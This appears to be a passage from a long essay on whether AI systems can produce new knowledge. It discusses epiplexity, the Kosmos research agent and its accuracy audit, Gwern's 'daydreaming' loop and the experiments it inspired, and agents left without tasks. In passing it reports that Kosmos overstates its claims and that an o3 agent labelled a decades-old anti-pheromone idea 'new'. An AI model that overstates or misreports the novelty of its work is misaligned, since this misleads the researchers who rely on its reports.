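For an AI system, *D* includes everything it has received: the folder of papers, its instructions, and whatever its weights retain from training. The delivery firm's past records and the new program already implied the shorter total, so the agent gathered no new evidence overnight, even though it seemed to. To find out whether the routes would save distance next month, the firm would have to send out its vans.

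### What limited computing leaves hidden

The inequality can make computing look less useful than it is, because it doesn't account for the effort needed to extract information. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes, 89 and 97. The number fully determines those primes, so in Shannon's theory, stating them adds no information, but it still saves someone working by hand a good deal of work. Mathematics consists largely of such consequences, which is how the agent that Huang and colleagues built could set mathematical records without new observations of the physical world.

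*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information that takes the observer's computing power into account. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned only from the rules and from games against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short to describe, so standard theories of information imply that the trained model contains almost no new information. But the model is large and plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues conclude that those theories leave out something important.

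Their measure starts from a way of describing data in two parts. The first part is a program *P* that predicts the data, and the second is the detail that *P* fails to predict. The total length is

length(*P*) + log₂(1 / *P*(data)),

where *P*(data) is the probability the program gives to what actually occurred. An observer with limited computing may use only programs that run within a time limit. Among those, choose the program that gives the smallest total. Its length is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and measures the structure that this observer can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which counts everything that looks random to the same observer.

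A list of random passwords has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing to learn from it. There is more to learn from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every step, but a limited observer does better by learning about the moving shapes that emerge, such as "gliders", which do not appear in the rules. The limited observer's model can therefore contain more structure than the program that produced the data.

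Finzi and colleagues also give a rough way to estimate epiplexity from training, which is to add up how far a model's prediction error lies above its final value. For example, a model might read four batches of 1,000 tokens with average errors of 5, 4, 3 and 3 bits per token. The excess over the final error is 2,000 bits in the first batch and 1,000 in the second, so the estimate is 3,000 bits of learned structure. The remaining 3 bits per token are unpredictable for this model, though perhaps not for a better one.

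Finzi and colleagues write that computation can create information in this sense. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, because epiplexity measures what an observer can extract from data, while *I*(*W*; *D*) measures how much information the data contain about the world. A longer night of computing could help a system find a pattern it had missed in the fish-oil literature, but it would not settle *z*. High epiplexity also does not mean that the pattern is relevant to a particular question.

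How much a system gets from a corpus also depends on how much text it retrieves at once. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, tested eight retrieval systems on questions about scientific papers. On a set of 81 papers, Graphiti scored clearly highest, but it returned up to 2.6 million characters for each question. When they limited the systems to about 30,000 characters, Graphiti's knowledge-graph output came last with 5.27 out of 10, while a simple search scored 7.25. On another set, of 252 papers, adding keyword matching to a search by meaning improved scores more than any other change they measured. The papers contained the answers to these questions, so the test shows how much of a known corpus a system can miss before it looks for anything new.

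### Twelve hours with one dataset

Kosmos runs many agents on the same material. A scientist gives it a research objective and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). The scientist cannot intervene again until the run ends, so the whole run is between-session research.

Kosmos works in cycles. In each cycle, it launches up to ten tasks in parallel, with some agents writing code to analyse the data and others searching the literature. Summaries of their results go into a shared "world model", a structured memory store that Kosmos uses to choose the next cycle's tasks. Without it, an agent analysing gene activity would not have access to what another had just found in the literature about the same gene.

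An average run involves 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks. The analysis agents execute about 42,000 lines of code, roughly 250 per task, and the literature agents read about 1,500 full papers. When Kosmos marks the objective complete, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or the code behind it.

Kosmos's literature agents can search widely, but its dataset stays fixed. It cannot fetch other public data to check a result, and it does not handle images or raw genetic sequences well. Mitchener and colleagues found that it gave the best insights when people had already labelled, formatted and normalised the data. People therefore supply the selection and cleaning of the data, much as Lenat supplied AM's starting concepts.

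### Which statements held up

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Expert scientists classified each as supported or refuted, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos cited for it. The paper gives the total and the percentages, and the counts below are the only whole numbers that fit them.

| Kind of statement | Supported | Share | How the expert checked it |
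|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | Repeated the analysis on the dataset |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | Looked for support in published papers |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | Judged whether the inference was reasonable |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | |

Synthesis statements interpret results or connect them, as Swanson did with fish oil. The figure for them is the least certain of the three, since it rests on only 19 statements and has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 77%. Experts were told to assume that the background facts they received were correct and to judge only whether the conclusion followed. A reasonable inference from a wrong analysis could therefore count as supported, and even a sound inference from correct results could turn out false in the laboratory.

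One refuted synthesis statement came from a study of chilled mice. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a class of membrane fats in the cold mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted the difference as an adaptation that could preserve the membranes in the cold. But the untreated mice, at 30.6%, did not differ significantly from either group. The expert doubted that such a small change was meaningful and found too little information to support the interpretation.

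Other errors were plain mistakes. In the same study, Kosmos reported a strong correlation that the expert could not reproduce, apparently because an agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice. Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. It also creates measures that are hard to interpret, even when the statistics are sound.

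Newer models may do better at parts of this work. *DISCERN* (2026) scores language models, not Kosmos, on how they handle scientific evidence. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, scored 40 out of 100 for the correctness of its analysis, while seven newer models scored between 65 and 79. For the calibration of results, GPT-4.1 scored 30 and the others between 57 and 79. The newest models were not best at everything. GPT-6 Astra scored highest for handling challenges, at 91, but second-lowest for judgment on clean data, at 42, above only GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5 scored highest for that judgment, at 71.

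### More cycles, more findings

Mitchener and colleagues asked academic groups to assess Kosmos's output after 5, 10 and 20 cycles. The number of findings the groups considered valuable rose roughly linearly, with no plateau by cycle 20. The groups also estimated how long the work would have taken them without AI. Their average for a 20-cycle run was 6.14 months, about double the estimate for five cycles, so by this measure the amount of research grew more slowly than the number of cycles.

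A second estimate came from counting tasks. Reading 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each would take 375 hours, and doing 166 analyses at two hours each would take 332 hours, for a total of about 4.1 months of full-time work. This is the time a person would need to repeat everything Kosmos did, including work that led nowhere, so it does not measure the value of the results. The academic groups' estimates come closer to measuring that value, but they are subjective, and several of the people who evaluated Kosmos's output co-authored the paper.

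The run on Alzheimer's disease suggests that a longer investigation does not always produce a better report. Kosmos ran for 35 cycles and produced reports after the 8th and the 35th. The researchers found the earlier report more cohesive. They wrote new titles and summaries based on it, then had Kosmos generate a final report using these and the analyses from all 35 cycles. People chose which line of work to carry forward, as in Lenat's morning reviews of EURISKO.

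Choosing among the claims also takes experts time. Each report contains three or four discovery narratives, with about 25 claims in each. No automatic method can reliably identify which claims are accurate, new and important, so a longer run gives experts more to read.

### Findings that Kosmos had not read

Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three match results that human researchers had already reached, though Kosmos did not open the researchers' papers during the runs. The evidence that Kosmos had not obtained the result some other way is stronger in some of these three cases than in others.

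The strongest case is the study of chilled mice. Researchers had found that activating certain brain cells lowers a mouse's temperature and protects its brain from injury, but they had not yet published their analysis of the chemical changes involved. Kosmos was given their data and asked which changes might explain the protection. Like the researchers, it identified nucleotide metabolism (the handling of the building blocks of DNA and RNA) and concluded that cold brains were recycling these compounds. Nine of its top 15 compounds matched theirs. Both analyses used the same measurements, so the near-perfect agreement between their estimates of how much the compounds changed (*R*² = 0.998) is less impressive than it sounds.

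Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brains were making new nucleotides from scratch, but the data could not settle this. They recorded the amount of each compound at one moment, and an amount can rise because production speeds up or because consumption slows down. Only measurements over time could distinguish the two, so more analysis of the same file would not have helped. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the conclusion was not definitive.

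In the second case, Kosmos analysed data on solar cells made under varying conditions. It found that humidity during a heating step was the most important factor and that cells failed above about 60 grams of water per cubic metre of air. The researchers' paper had appeared only after Kosmos's language models were trained. Kosmos also found that the cells' current fell steadily as the amount of solvent vapour rose, a relationship that nobody had reported and that the researchers later confirmed. But the instructions for this run contained lessons from earlier runs, including a warning that Kosmos had "previously miscalculated" one property of the cells and directions on which values to trust.

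In the third case, Kosmos analyzed wiring diagrams of nerve cells from five species and found that the number of connections per cell follows a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. A paper with this result had been online since February 2025, so it might have been in the models' training data. Mitchener and colleagues therefore ran Kosmos again with models whose training ended before the paper appeared. This is a less drastic control than training a model only on old text. The new run reproduced the log-normal result and the way connections scale with the length of a cell.

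This control makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, although the match was looser than in the mouse study. Kosmos's fitted values correlated with the published ones at 0.77 for connection points and 0.46 for partner cells, and the researchers left out some fits that made no sense. The instructions also narrowed the search. Kosmos was to compare the distributions of four measures across species and, if possible, link the measures to one another, which is close to a description of the paper's main results.

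So the three cases are good evidence that Kosmos can reach a correct conclusion without having read it. They are weaker evidence that it can find a question worth asking, because researchers had chosen the question and gathered data suited to answering it. The cases also don't show how often Kosmos succeeds. Mitchener and colleagues selected the seven discoveries, and they report that separate runs may reach different results and that rewording the objective can change the direction of the work.

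*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for discovery, which excludes "rediscovering an answer already present in a training set." It recommends testing systems on questions whose answers are not yet available. CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein shapes, does this by using unreleased structures. The mouse study comes closest to such a test, since its answer existed but was unpublished. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also recommends reporting novelty, correctness and human involvement separately. For Kosmos, human involvement would include cleaning the data, writing warnings into the instructions and editing the summaries.

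Mitchener and colleagues also present a finding that the scientists who collected the data had missed. It concerns the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Using data on gene activity in mice aged 6 to 28 months, Kosmos found that vulnerable cells there produce fewer flippases as they age. These proteins keep a certain fat on the inside of the cell membrane. Biologists already knew that the same fat on the outside acts as an "eat-me" signal to microglia, the brain's clean-up cells. Kosmos combined the two facts and proposed that ageing cells lose their flippases and display the signal, so microglia eat them.

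This idea follows Swanson's pattern, with one link from a dataset and the other from the literature. It also needed outside evidence, which Kosmos could not fetch. The researchers supplied another group's mouse data, where the same changes appeared in weaker form, and data from human brains, where four out of five repeat analyses supported the idea. Kosmos's data-analysis agent ran these checks after receiving the claim to test, so they were not fully independent. All the datasets record gene activity, so none shows the fat appearing on the outside of the cells or microglia eating the cells.

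## A proposal to let language models daydream

Kosmos cannot start until a scientist gives it a research objective. *LLM Daydreaming*, a 2025 essay by Gwern Branwen, proposes a process that would need no objective. A language model would keep pairing items from its memory while nobody was using it, and save any connection that looked valuable.

Gwern wanted to explain why language models, despite their vast knowledge, had produced no major breakthrough. He suggested two reasons. The first is that their weights are frozen, so they cannot learn from experience, and he knew of no person unable to form new memories who had produced a major new idea. The second is that they do not think in the background, whereas human brains stay active at rest and can bring up a thought about something a person has not considered for years. Gwern says the proposal came to him this way while he was writing about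 the aesthetics of video games. He does not claim to know how the brain does this, and he offers the loop only as an example of what an answer could look like.

His 2025 premise is now out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps by computer the next day. Alpöge chose the problem, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search to a setting where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A model can therefore contribute to a breakthrough without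 a daydreaming loop, though such a loop might still find connections nobody had thought to ask about.

### Draw, link, score, store

In Gwern's design, a program repeats four steps:

1. It draws two items at random from a store of facts or passages.
2. It gives both to a model, the generator, with an instruction to find a deep, non-obvious connection, such as an analogy, a hypothesis or a research question.
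3. It gives the result to a second model, the critic, which scores it from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. If the scores are high enough, it adds the result to the store, where a later draw can pick it up.

Gwern's proposal relies on a critic because recognising a good idea is often easier than producing one. Gwern also thinks the program only needs to combine ideas in pairs. If it stores a link between A and B, it can later combine that link with C. The program would miss trios in which no two ideas make an interesting pair, but he suspects these are too rare to matter.

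The draw is random because the most valuable connections may lie between items that seem unrelated. Searching at random takes a lot of computation, just as AM became far slower when Lenat removed its ranking of tasks.

### Fifty million pairs

A pool of *N* items contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 items give 49,995,000 pairs. Suppose one pair in 10,000 leads to an idea worth keeping, and the critic passes exactly these ideas. Suppose also that each trial (one call to the generator and one to the critic) costs one cent. With these invented figures, trying every pair once would cost $499,950 and produce about 5,000 ideas, at $100 each.

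Storing those ideas would enlarge the pool to 15,000 items and 112,492,500 pairs, more than twice as many as before. Each idea added to a pool of *N* items creates *N* new pairs, which yield about *pN* further hits at a hit rate of *p*. Here *pN* starts at 1 and rises as the pool grows, so the supply of new ideas never runs out. If the pool had started with 1,000 items, *pN* would be 0.1, and the loop would stop finding new ideas after about 56.

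But a growing supply of pairs does not make the loop faster. A budget of 100 dollars a night pays for 10,000 trials and yields about one idea, whether the pool holds 10,000 items or 15,000. At that rate, testing the original pairs alone would take almost 14 years.

Based on the human brain, Gwern guesses that background search might take up to 20 times as much computing as the tasks people request. A user who spent $5 a day on ordinary requests would then spend up to $100 a day on daydreaming. He offers this as a rough upper bound, but he also writes that a good system might cost about 100 times as much per task. Few users would pay even 20 times as much, so he expects AI companies to run the background search themselves and train smaller, cheaper models on the results.

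The economist Martin Weitzman had described the same bottleneck for whole economies. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) modelled new ideas as crosses between old ones, as when an agricultural station cross-pollinates plants. He concluded that there are more than enough combinations to try, so the ultimate limit is people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

Without that limit, growth can be explosive. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) models a pool that gains items through combination and sometimes loses them. The pool grows very little for a long time and then shoots up. But its growth rate rises with the number of possible combinations, while a loop on a fixed nightly budget tries the same number of combinations every night.

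### Why the best idea improves slowly

Counting stored ideas treats them all as equally good. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2021) instead asks how the best idea improves, treating the value of each combination as an independent draw from one probability distribution. He repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof once objected that most combinations are "like chicken ice cream".

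After *K* draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/*K*. This holds for any continuous distribution, because each draw is equally likely to be the largest. How much the best improves depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how quickly very high values become rare. In a thin-tailed case, the exponential distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds *x* is e^(−*θx*), where a larger *θ* makes high values rarer. The best of *K* draws then grows roughly as log(*K*)/*θ*, using the natural logarithm. With *θ* = 1 and one cent per trial, the figures are:

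| Trials | Total cost | Chance that the next trial is the best yet | Approximate best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 dollar | 1 in 100 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 dollars | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 1 million | 10,000 dollars | 1 in 1 million | 13.8 |
| 100 million | 1 million dollars | 1 in 100 million | 18.4 |

One night's budget of 100 dollars reaches 9.2, but doubling that value takes a million dollars.

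A growing pool of ingredients can offset the slowdown. In the 2022 version of Jones's paper, a recipe can include or omit each of *N* ingredients, which gives 2^*N* recipes. One more ingredient doubles the number of recipes and, with *θ* = 1, raises the best value by log 2, or 0.69. The best value therefore grows by the same steady percentage each year as the number of ingredients. If only the number of draws grows by a steady percentage, the best value rises by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth falls towards zero.

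Gwern cites Jones's model to argue that the loop could keep producing innovations, perhaps at an explosive rate. But in that model, a growing number of researchers evaluate all the recipes. With 10,000 ingredients, the number of recipes has 3,011 digits. A loop limited to pairs has far fewer combinations to try, and even if it tried them all, doubling the number of ingredients would raise the best value by only 1.39. Jones also assumes that a recipe's value doesn't depend on how good its ingredients are. Gwern's loop would have an advantage if good ideas made better ingredients than random facts. That is plausible, but it isn't part of Jones's argument.

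The slowdown would be milder if very good ideas were less rare. Under a thick-tailed Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, a hundredfold increase in draws multiplies the best value by ten. Jones favours thin tails because they imply that steady growth needs a growing flow of valuable ideas, and the annual numbers of patents and academic papers have risen. He also cites evidence that the share of US patents based on a new combination of technologies grew from 50% in the 1800s to over 75%. This shows that combination is common, but not that it produces breakthroughs. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes the empirical support for the claim that it does as limited and often inconclusive.

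### When the critic is wrong

The calculations so far were for a perfect critic. Suppose the critic instead passes 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones. A night of 10,000 trials produces about one good idea, so on average the pool gains 0.9 good ideas and 100 bad ones. After 100 nights, it holds its 10,000 original items, 90 good ideas and about 10,000 bad ones, and three-quarters of all pairs include at least one bad idea. For half of the added ideas to be good, the critic could pass no more than about one bad idea in 11,000.

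The errors can also be systematic, because the loop keeps whatever the critic scores highly, including any kind of mistake the critic consistently misses. EURISKO's heuristic H59 rose to the top in a similar way, by getting credit for other rules' discoveries. Gwern calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asks whether an outside authority should review ideas before the program stores them. He treats this review as a possible refinement, but judging by the arithmetic, the loop seems to depend on it.

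*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), a later paper on machine "dreaming", describes a stage in which a model generates synthetic data to improve itself and updates its weights. This addresses Gwern's complaint about frozen weights, but a mistake in the weights would be harder to find and delete than one in a stored note.

### What builders found

The software engineer Sean Goedecke built a version of the loop and reports in *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas* that the models he tried tended to suggest vague links. Given fungal networks and touch screens, for example, they might suggest touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium", with no workable explanation of what that meant. The first step, collecting facts, was also difficult. Repeated requests for a random fact returned the same small set, so he had to collect facts one discipline at a time.

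Goedecke got better results when he limited the items to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem from a field he knew well. Before that, he often couldn't tell whether an idea was good. The revised system produced a few promising ideas that were new to him. It differed somewhat from the loop Gwern had described, because a person chose the problem and judged the answers.

*Daydream // Residue* (2026), a blog written by a scheduled program, stays closer to the original proposal. The program samples saved articles, notes, feeds and its own earlier outputs, and looks for the same mechanism under different names in unrelated fields. Most runs produce nothing. The blog lists 18 entries from 14 to 23 May 2026, with titles such as "The Same Force, Named Twice" and "Same Shortcut, Different Room". These titles nearly restate the program's instructions, which suggests that fixed instructions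 can make the outputs similar even when the inputs vary.

In *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, the programmer zby tested whether models could reinvent the daydreaming loop itself. zby gave a set of concepts to models released before mid-2025, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Language models scored the resulting essays, and the repository contains five of the highest-scoring ones for readers to check by hand. According to zby, the models "independently rediscovered" the mechanism. But zby had chosen the concepts with the answer in mind, and five selected essays do not show how often the models failed. The test is evidence that a model can assemble an idea from suitable parts, which is easier than finding those parts among 10,000 items.

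*ReMIND* (Sato, 2026) studied the roles of generator and critic more systematically. A "wake" model first gives its most predictable answer to a prompt about two concepts. A "dream" model answers the same prompt at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. A judge then rates the dream model's answer for consistency and summarizes its most novel idea in one sentence, and the wake model writes that idea up. Sato tried 19 arrangements of four models, and a separate model, GPT-5.2, scored the results for novelty from 1 to 5.

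Novelty rose most for the prompts about time and space. For prompts pairing the periodic table with tarot cards, it rose significantly in 11 of the 19 arrangements. Prompts on non-repeating tile patterns and traditional crafts, where the first answers already scored high, showed little systematic gain.

In one example, a dream about spacetime happened to include the word "pulley". The judge extracted the claim that "Time acts as a pulley that drives a clockwise rotation of geodesics", and the wake model built a coherent essay around it. The first answer scored 3 for novelty and the essay scored 5, but nobody checked whether the claim made physical sense. The judge gave most dreams the top score for consistency and mainly rejected those in which it found no novel idea, so it worked as a novelty filter. Sato acknowledges that having a language model score other language models is circular.

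### Changing the subject

*Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, separated the effect of a new subject from the effects of the other parts of such a loop. The experiment began with an elaborate design modelled on the brain, then removed parts of it over 24 conditions. In each run, a base model (one not further trained as an assistant) had to continue a single opening sentence for 4,500 tokens. Every condition used the same ten openings.

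Two simple changes accounted for most of the effect. A penalty made recently used tokens less likely, and an interruption inserted a new opening, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," every few hundred tokens. Claude Opus 5 then scored 96-token passages from 0 to 10, five times each, with the preceding 600 tokens as context. Ono Filho used the median score for each passage.

| Condition, main model | Surprise | Connection | Coherence |
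|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
| Penalty, new subject every 150 tokens | 3.02 | 3.68 | 6.12 |
| Full brain-inspired design | 2.70 | 1.85 | 6.02 |

The increase in surprise came from the new subject. A paragraph break alone had no detectable effect, and inserting a passage from the model's own earlier text left surprise at 1.51, about the same as with no interruption. This is a reason for caution about loops that reuse their own outputs, although Ono Filho reinserted raw text, whereas Gwern's loop would reuse selected ideas. Surprise was also lower when the model kept its earlier text in the context window. With a new subject every 300 tokens, it was 2.90 with that text and 3.75 when the model had only the opening sentence and the new subject.

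The judge's scores had two serious flaws. In an early version of the study, the passages could include the inserted sentences, so the judge credited the model with the experimenter's words. The second flaw came from using the same four sentences in rotation. When one recurred, the model often repeated what it had written after that sentence the previous time. With interruptions every 150 or 300 tokens, 65–80% of the judged passages were mostly copies. Many of the originals were too far back for the judge to see, so it scored the copies as surprising and well connected. Excluding the copied passages reduced the gain in surprise from interruptions every 150 tokens only from 1.42 to 1.19, but reduced the gain in connection from 2.37 to 0.71.

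The effect on surprise held up in a replication with ten new openings, for which Ono Filho wrote down the predictions in advance. Interruptions every 300 tokens raised surprise by 1.48, or by 0.82 without the copies. Three human readers agreed moderately with the judge about surprise, but they rated passages from the early version and did not rate connection.

None of this produced a good longer text. When the judge read whole documents, no condition averaged above 2.5 on any measure. Interrupting every 150 tokens reduced a document's overall surprise from 1.40 to 0.10, because the text kept restarting. In another condition, Claude Opus 5 acted as a critic, checking before each planned interruption whether the latest passage was good enough to continue. It let 40 of 300 passages continue, but this made no detectable difference compared with interrupting at fixed times.

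Ono Filho also tried an objectively testable task, writing rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. Inserting a new suggestion every 300 tokens raised the number of distinct working rules from 1.8 to 5.1 per run but did not improve the best rule. Removing the earlier text as well improved the best rule slightly. The interruptions produced more candidates to test, just as Gwern's random pairs would produce more candidates for the critic.

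### The world never answers

A more basic objection came in November 2026. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore by chance. Changing the temperature or the retrieved text changes what a model produces, but the rule that turns a context into a prediction stays the same. For them, a curious agent has to do four things:

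- predict how its environment will respond to its actions
- improve those predictions from what it observes
- choose actions for what it expects to learn from them
- keep the improvement after the context window is gone

An open-ended agent must also choose what to investigate. Gwern's loop partly does this and stores its results, but it never makes predictions that could be tested against the world. The critic only evaluates the generator's text.

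Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent studying a new material. An agent that explores by chance lists varied hypotheses and tests them in any order. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. They also describe a known trap called the noisy TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for surprise may keep watching random static because static never becomes predictable. Sato's pulley carries a similar risk, since the high temperature supplied the noise and the judge selected for novelty.

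The best reply is that a model with frozen weights can still learn from evidence in its context window. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this, but they note that such learning disappears with the context and does not by itself determine what the agent does next. A memory store and a rule for choosing experiments can address both problems. Their paper cites WorldLLM, which does so without changing any weights. It keeps hypotheses in plain language, revises them after each observation and looks for cases that it predicts badly. Frozen weights are therefore not the decisive obstacle. A daydreaming loop could meet much of the objection by testing its ideas and using the results to choose what to try next.

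One can also accept their definition of curiosity and still defend the loop. An agent that explores by chance can produce an original hypothesis, and someone else can test it, as happened with Swanson's fish oil hypothesis. In mathematics, a proof checker can test hypotheses automatically. But few tests of ideas about the physical world cost as little as one cent. If each test took a day in a laboratory, the loop could not test 10,000 ideas a night, and it would again need a critic to choose the few worth testing.

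## What agents investigate when they are given no task

Gwern's loop would draw its subjects at random. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) instead ran agents on six leading models of the time, gave them no task, and told them to do what they wanted.

### Ten cycles without a task

The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Grok 4 from xAI. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In each cycle, the model reasoned, used its tools and finished with a private note, which began the next cycle. It had a memory store and could message a human operator, who answered but could not start a conversation. It could not search the web or run code.

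Each cycle began with the same instructions, which described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and continued, "You have no external task and can do what you want." They also told it to choose what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!"

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

- **Systematic production (7 runs).** The agent gave itself a project and worked through it in stages. One GPT-5 agent, for example, built a system for managing personal knowledge.
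- **Methodological self-inquiry (4 runs).** The agent formed hypotheses about its own behaviour and tried to test them.
- **Recursive conceptualization (7 runs).** The agent developed a philosophical account of its own nature.

| Model | Production | Self-inquiry | Conceptualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
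| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the six models followed the same pattern in all their runs. If the 18 labels were shuffled at random, that many models would have uniform labels only about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that Szeider's labels are correct, but some runs were hard to classify. For example, he labeled a Grok agent's attempt to engineer emotions as production but noted its "philosophical undertones". Low temperature settings may also have made repeated runs more alike, although Grok 4 ran at temperature zero and still produced all three patterns.

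The self-inquiry runs resembled science more in form than in substance. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it began by reading its own notes instead. The agent decided that consulting itself first was "consistent with my nature", and for its next test it predicted only a broad category of action. It could have explained any outcome this way, so it learned very little from the experiment.

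The operator also influenced some runs. When an Opus agent linked its situation to Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems, the operator questioned the connection, and the agent turned to scientific theories of consciousness. Later the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent made finitude its main theme. On average, Sonnet, Opus and Gemini agents sent between 5.3 and 8.3 messages per run, while GPT-5, Grok and o3 agents sent between 0.7 and 2.3. The models that mostly studied themselves therefore also talked most with a person. It isn't clear whether the conversations encouraged the philosophy or the philosophy encouraged the conversations.

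Szeider attributes the patterns to training, and the differences between models support this explanation. He suggests that GPT-5 and o3 have a strong trained tendency to complete tasks, so they invent a task when nobody gives them one. But he used only one set of instructions, so his experiment cannot show how much the wording contributed. The instructions told the model that it "exists in cycles" and writes notes to itself, which already suggests a subject to investigate. The tools also mattered, because an agent that cannot look things up or run experiments has little to investigate except what it learned in training and what it has just written.

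### "New idea": negative pheromones

One o3 agent chose a subject outside itself, ant colonies, and moved on to ant-colony optimization. This is a method for problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Simulated ants build routes one link at a time and leave "pheromone", a number stored for each link. The shortest route so far gets extra pheromone, so later ants tend to reuse its links, and the whole colony can settle on a mediocre route.

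In the third to fifth cycles, the agent wrote "New idea: leveraging 'negative pheromones' as an explicit penalty signal". Links that had turned out badly would get a second, repellent pheromone. The agent proposed dividing a link's attractiveness by 1 + *τ*ₙ^*γ*, where *τ*ₙ is the amount of negative pheromone and *γ* sets how strongly it repels. If two links are equally attractive, an ant takes each half the time. Adding a negative pheromone of 3 to one of them, with *γ* = 1, cuts its attractiveness to a quarter, so ants choose it 20% of the time.

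The agent then analysed a model with two links and connected the idea with reward shaping, a way of guiding systems that learn by trial and error. It wrote a simulation in Python but could not run it. In the last cycle it traced the program's execution by reasoning, predicted that the new method would fail less often, and found four bugs. The run ended before the agent had fixed them.

The algorithm's central idea was more than twenty years old, although Szeider calls the algorithm "novel". Montgomery and Randall (2002), in *Anti-pheromone as a tool for better exploration of search space*, tested three versions of it. One halved the pheromone on every link of the worst route in each round. Another kept a separate pheromone for bad routes, much as the agent proposed. The last made two ants in ten prefer links with little pheromone. Montgomery and Randall credited earlier researchers with the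 idea of anti-pheromone. A chronology by Blum (2024) dates the first use of such "negative learning" in ant-colony optimization to 1999. Ramos, Rodrigues and Louçã had also already used the agent's name for it, describing an algorithm with a "negative pheromone" in *Second Order Swarm Intelligence*.

In *Insect communication*, Robinson, Jackson and colleagues (2005) found that Pharaoh's ants mark unrewarding paths with a repellent that works as a "no entry" sign. Science News' *Unway Sign* reports that researchers had modelled a hypothetical repellent in the 1990s and found that it made trails far more efficient, but that reviewers were "scathing". The repellent remained hypothetical until researchers observed its use in ants.

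So the general idea already existed, though the agent's exact formula or its link to reward shaping might have been new. It is also unclear whether the idea was new to the system, since o3 may well have learned about anti-pheromone in training. "New idea" meant at most that the idea had not yet come up in that run.

Besides correcting the claim, a literature search could have shown the agent that its idea's main weakness, poor results on large problems, had already been measured. Montgomery and Randall tried their versions on seven problems with 24 to 442 cities. Halving the pheromone on bad routes gave better results than the standard method on problems with fewer than 100 cities, but worse results above 200. Keeping a separate pheromone for bad routes did worse on all but the two smallest problems. In *Adding Negative Learning to Ant Colony Optimization*, Nurcahyadi and Blum (2021) write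 that decades of attempts "mostly" had "limited success", then present their own version. With access to this work, the agent could have started its eight cycles of development from the known failures on large problems.

### Later experiments with other tools

Szeider's study was small, with eighteen runs of ten cycles each, and newer models have since replaced all six that it used. The closest later experiments changed the tools and instructions as well as the models, so they are not exact replications.

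In an informal test described in *Does AI Get Bored?*, Kellogg told models they had "10 hours" to use however they liked. The only replies they received were reminders of the time left. Many models repeated themselves or kept offering to help. GPT-5 planned a routine and followed it, designing a programming language and writing a five-part story. This fits its behaviour in Szeider's runs. Opus 4.1 opened with profound-sounding remarks but soon fell into repetition, so its long philosophical projects in Szeider's runs may have depended on the memory store or on an operator who answered.

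In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) ran a much larger test with ten models, many of them small. They gave agents a folder of public-service records, such as hospital staffing tables, and up to 50 steps. Under open-ended prompts, including "Do what you want", 80% of runs ended at the step or time limit with no file written. In 18.7% of runs, agents produced something or took up a task of their own, compared with 16.0% in a nearly empty folder. The design partly caused this inactivity, because agents had no way to ask a person anything, and in about a third of the runs with records they said they needed an instruction.

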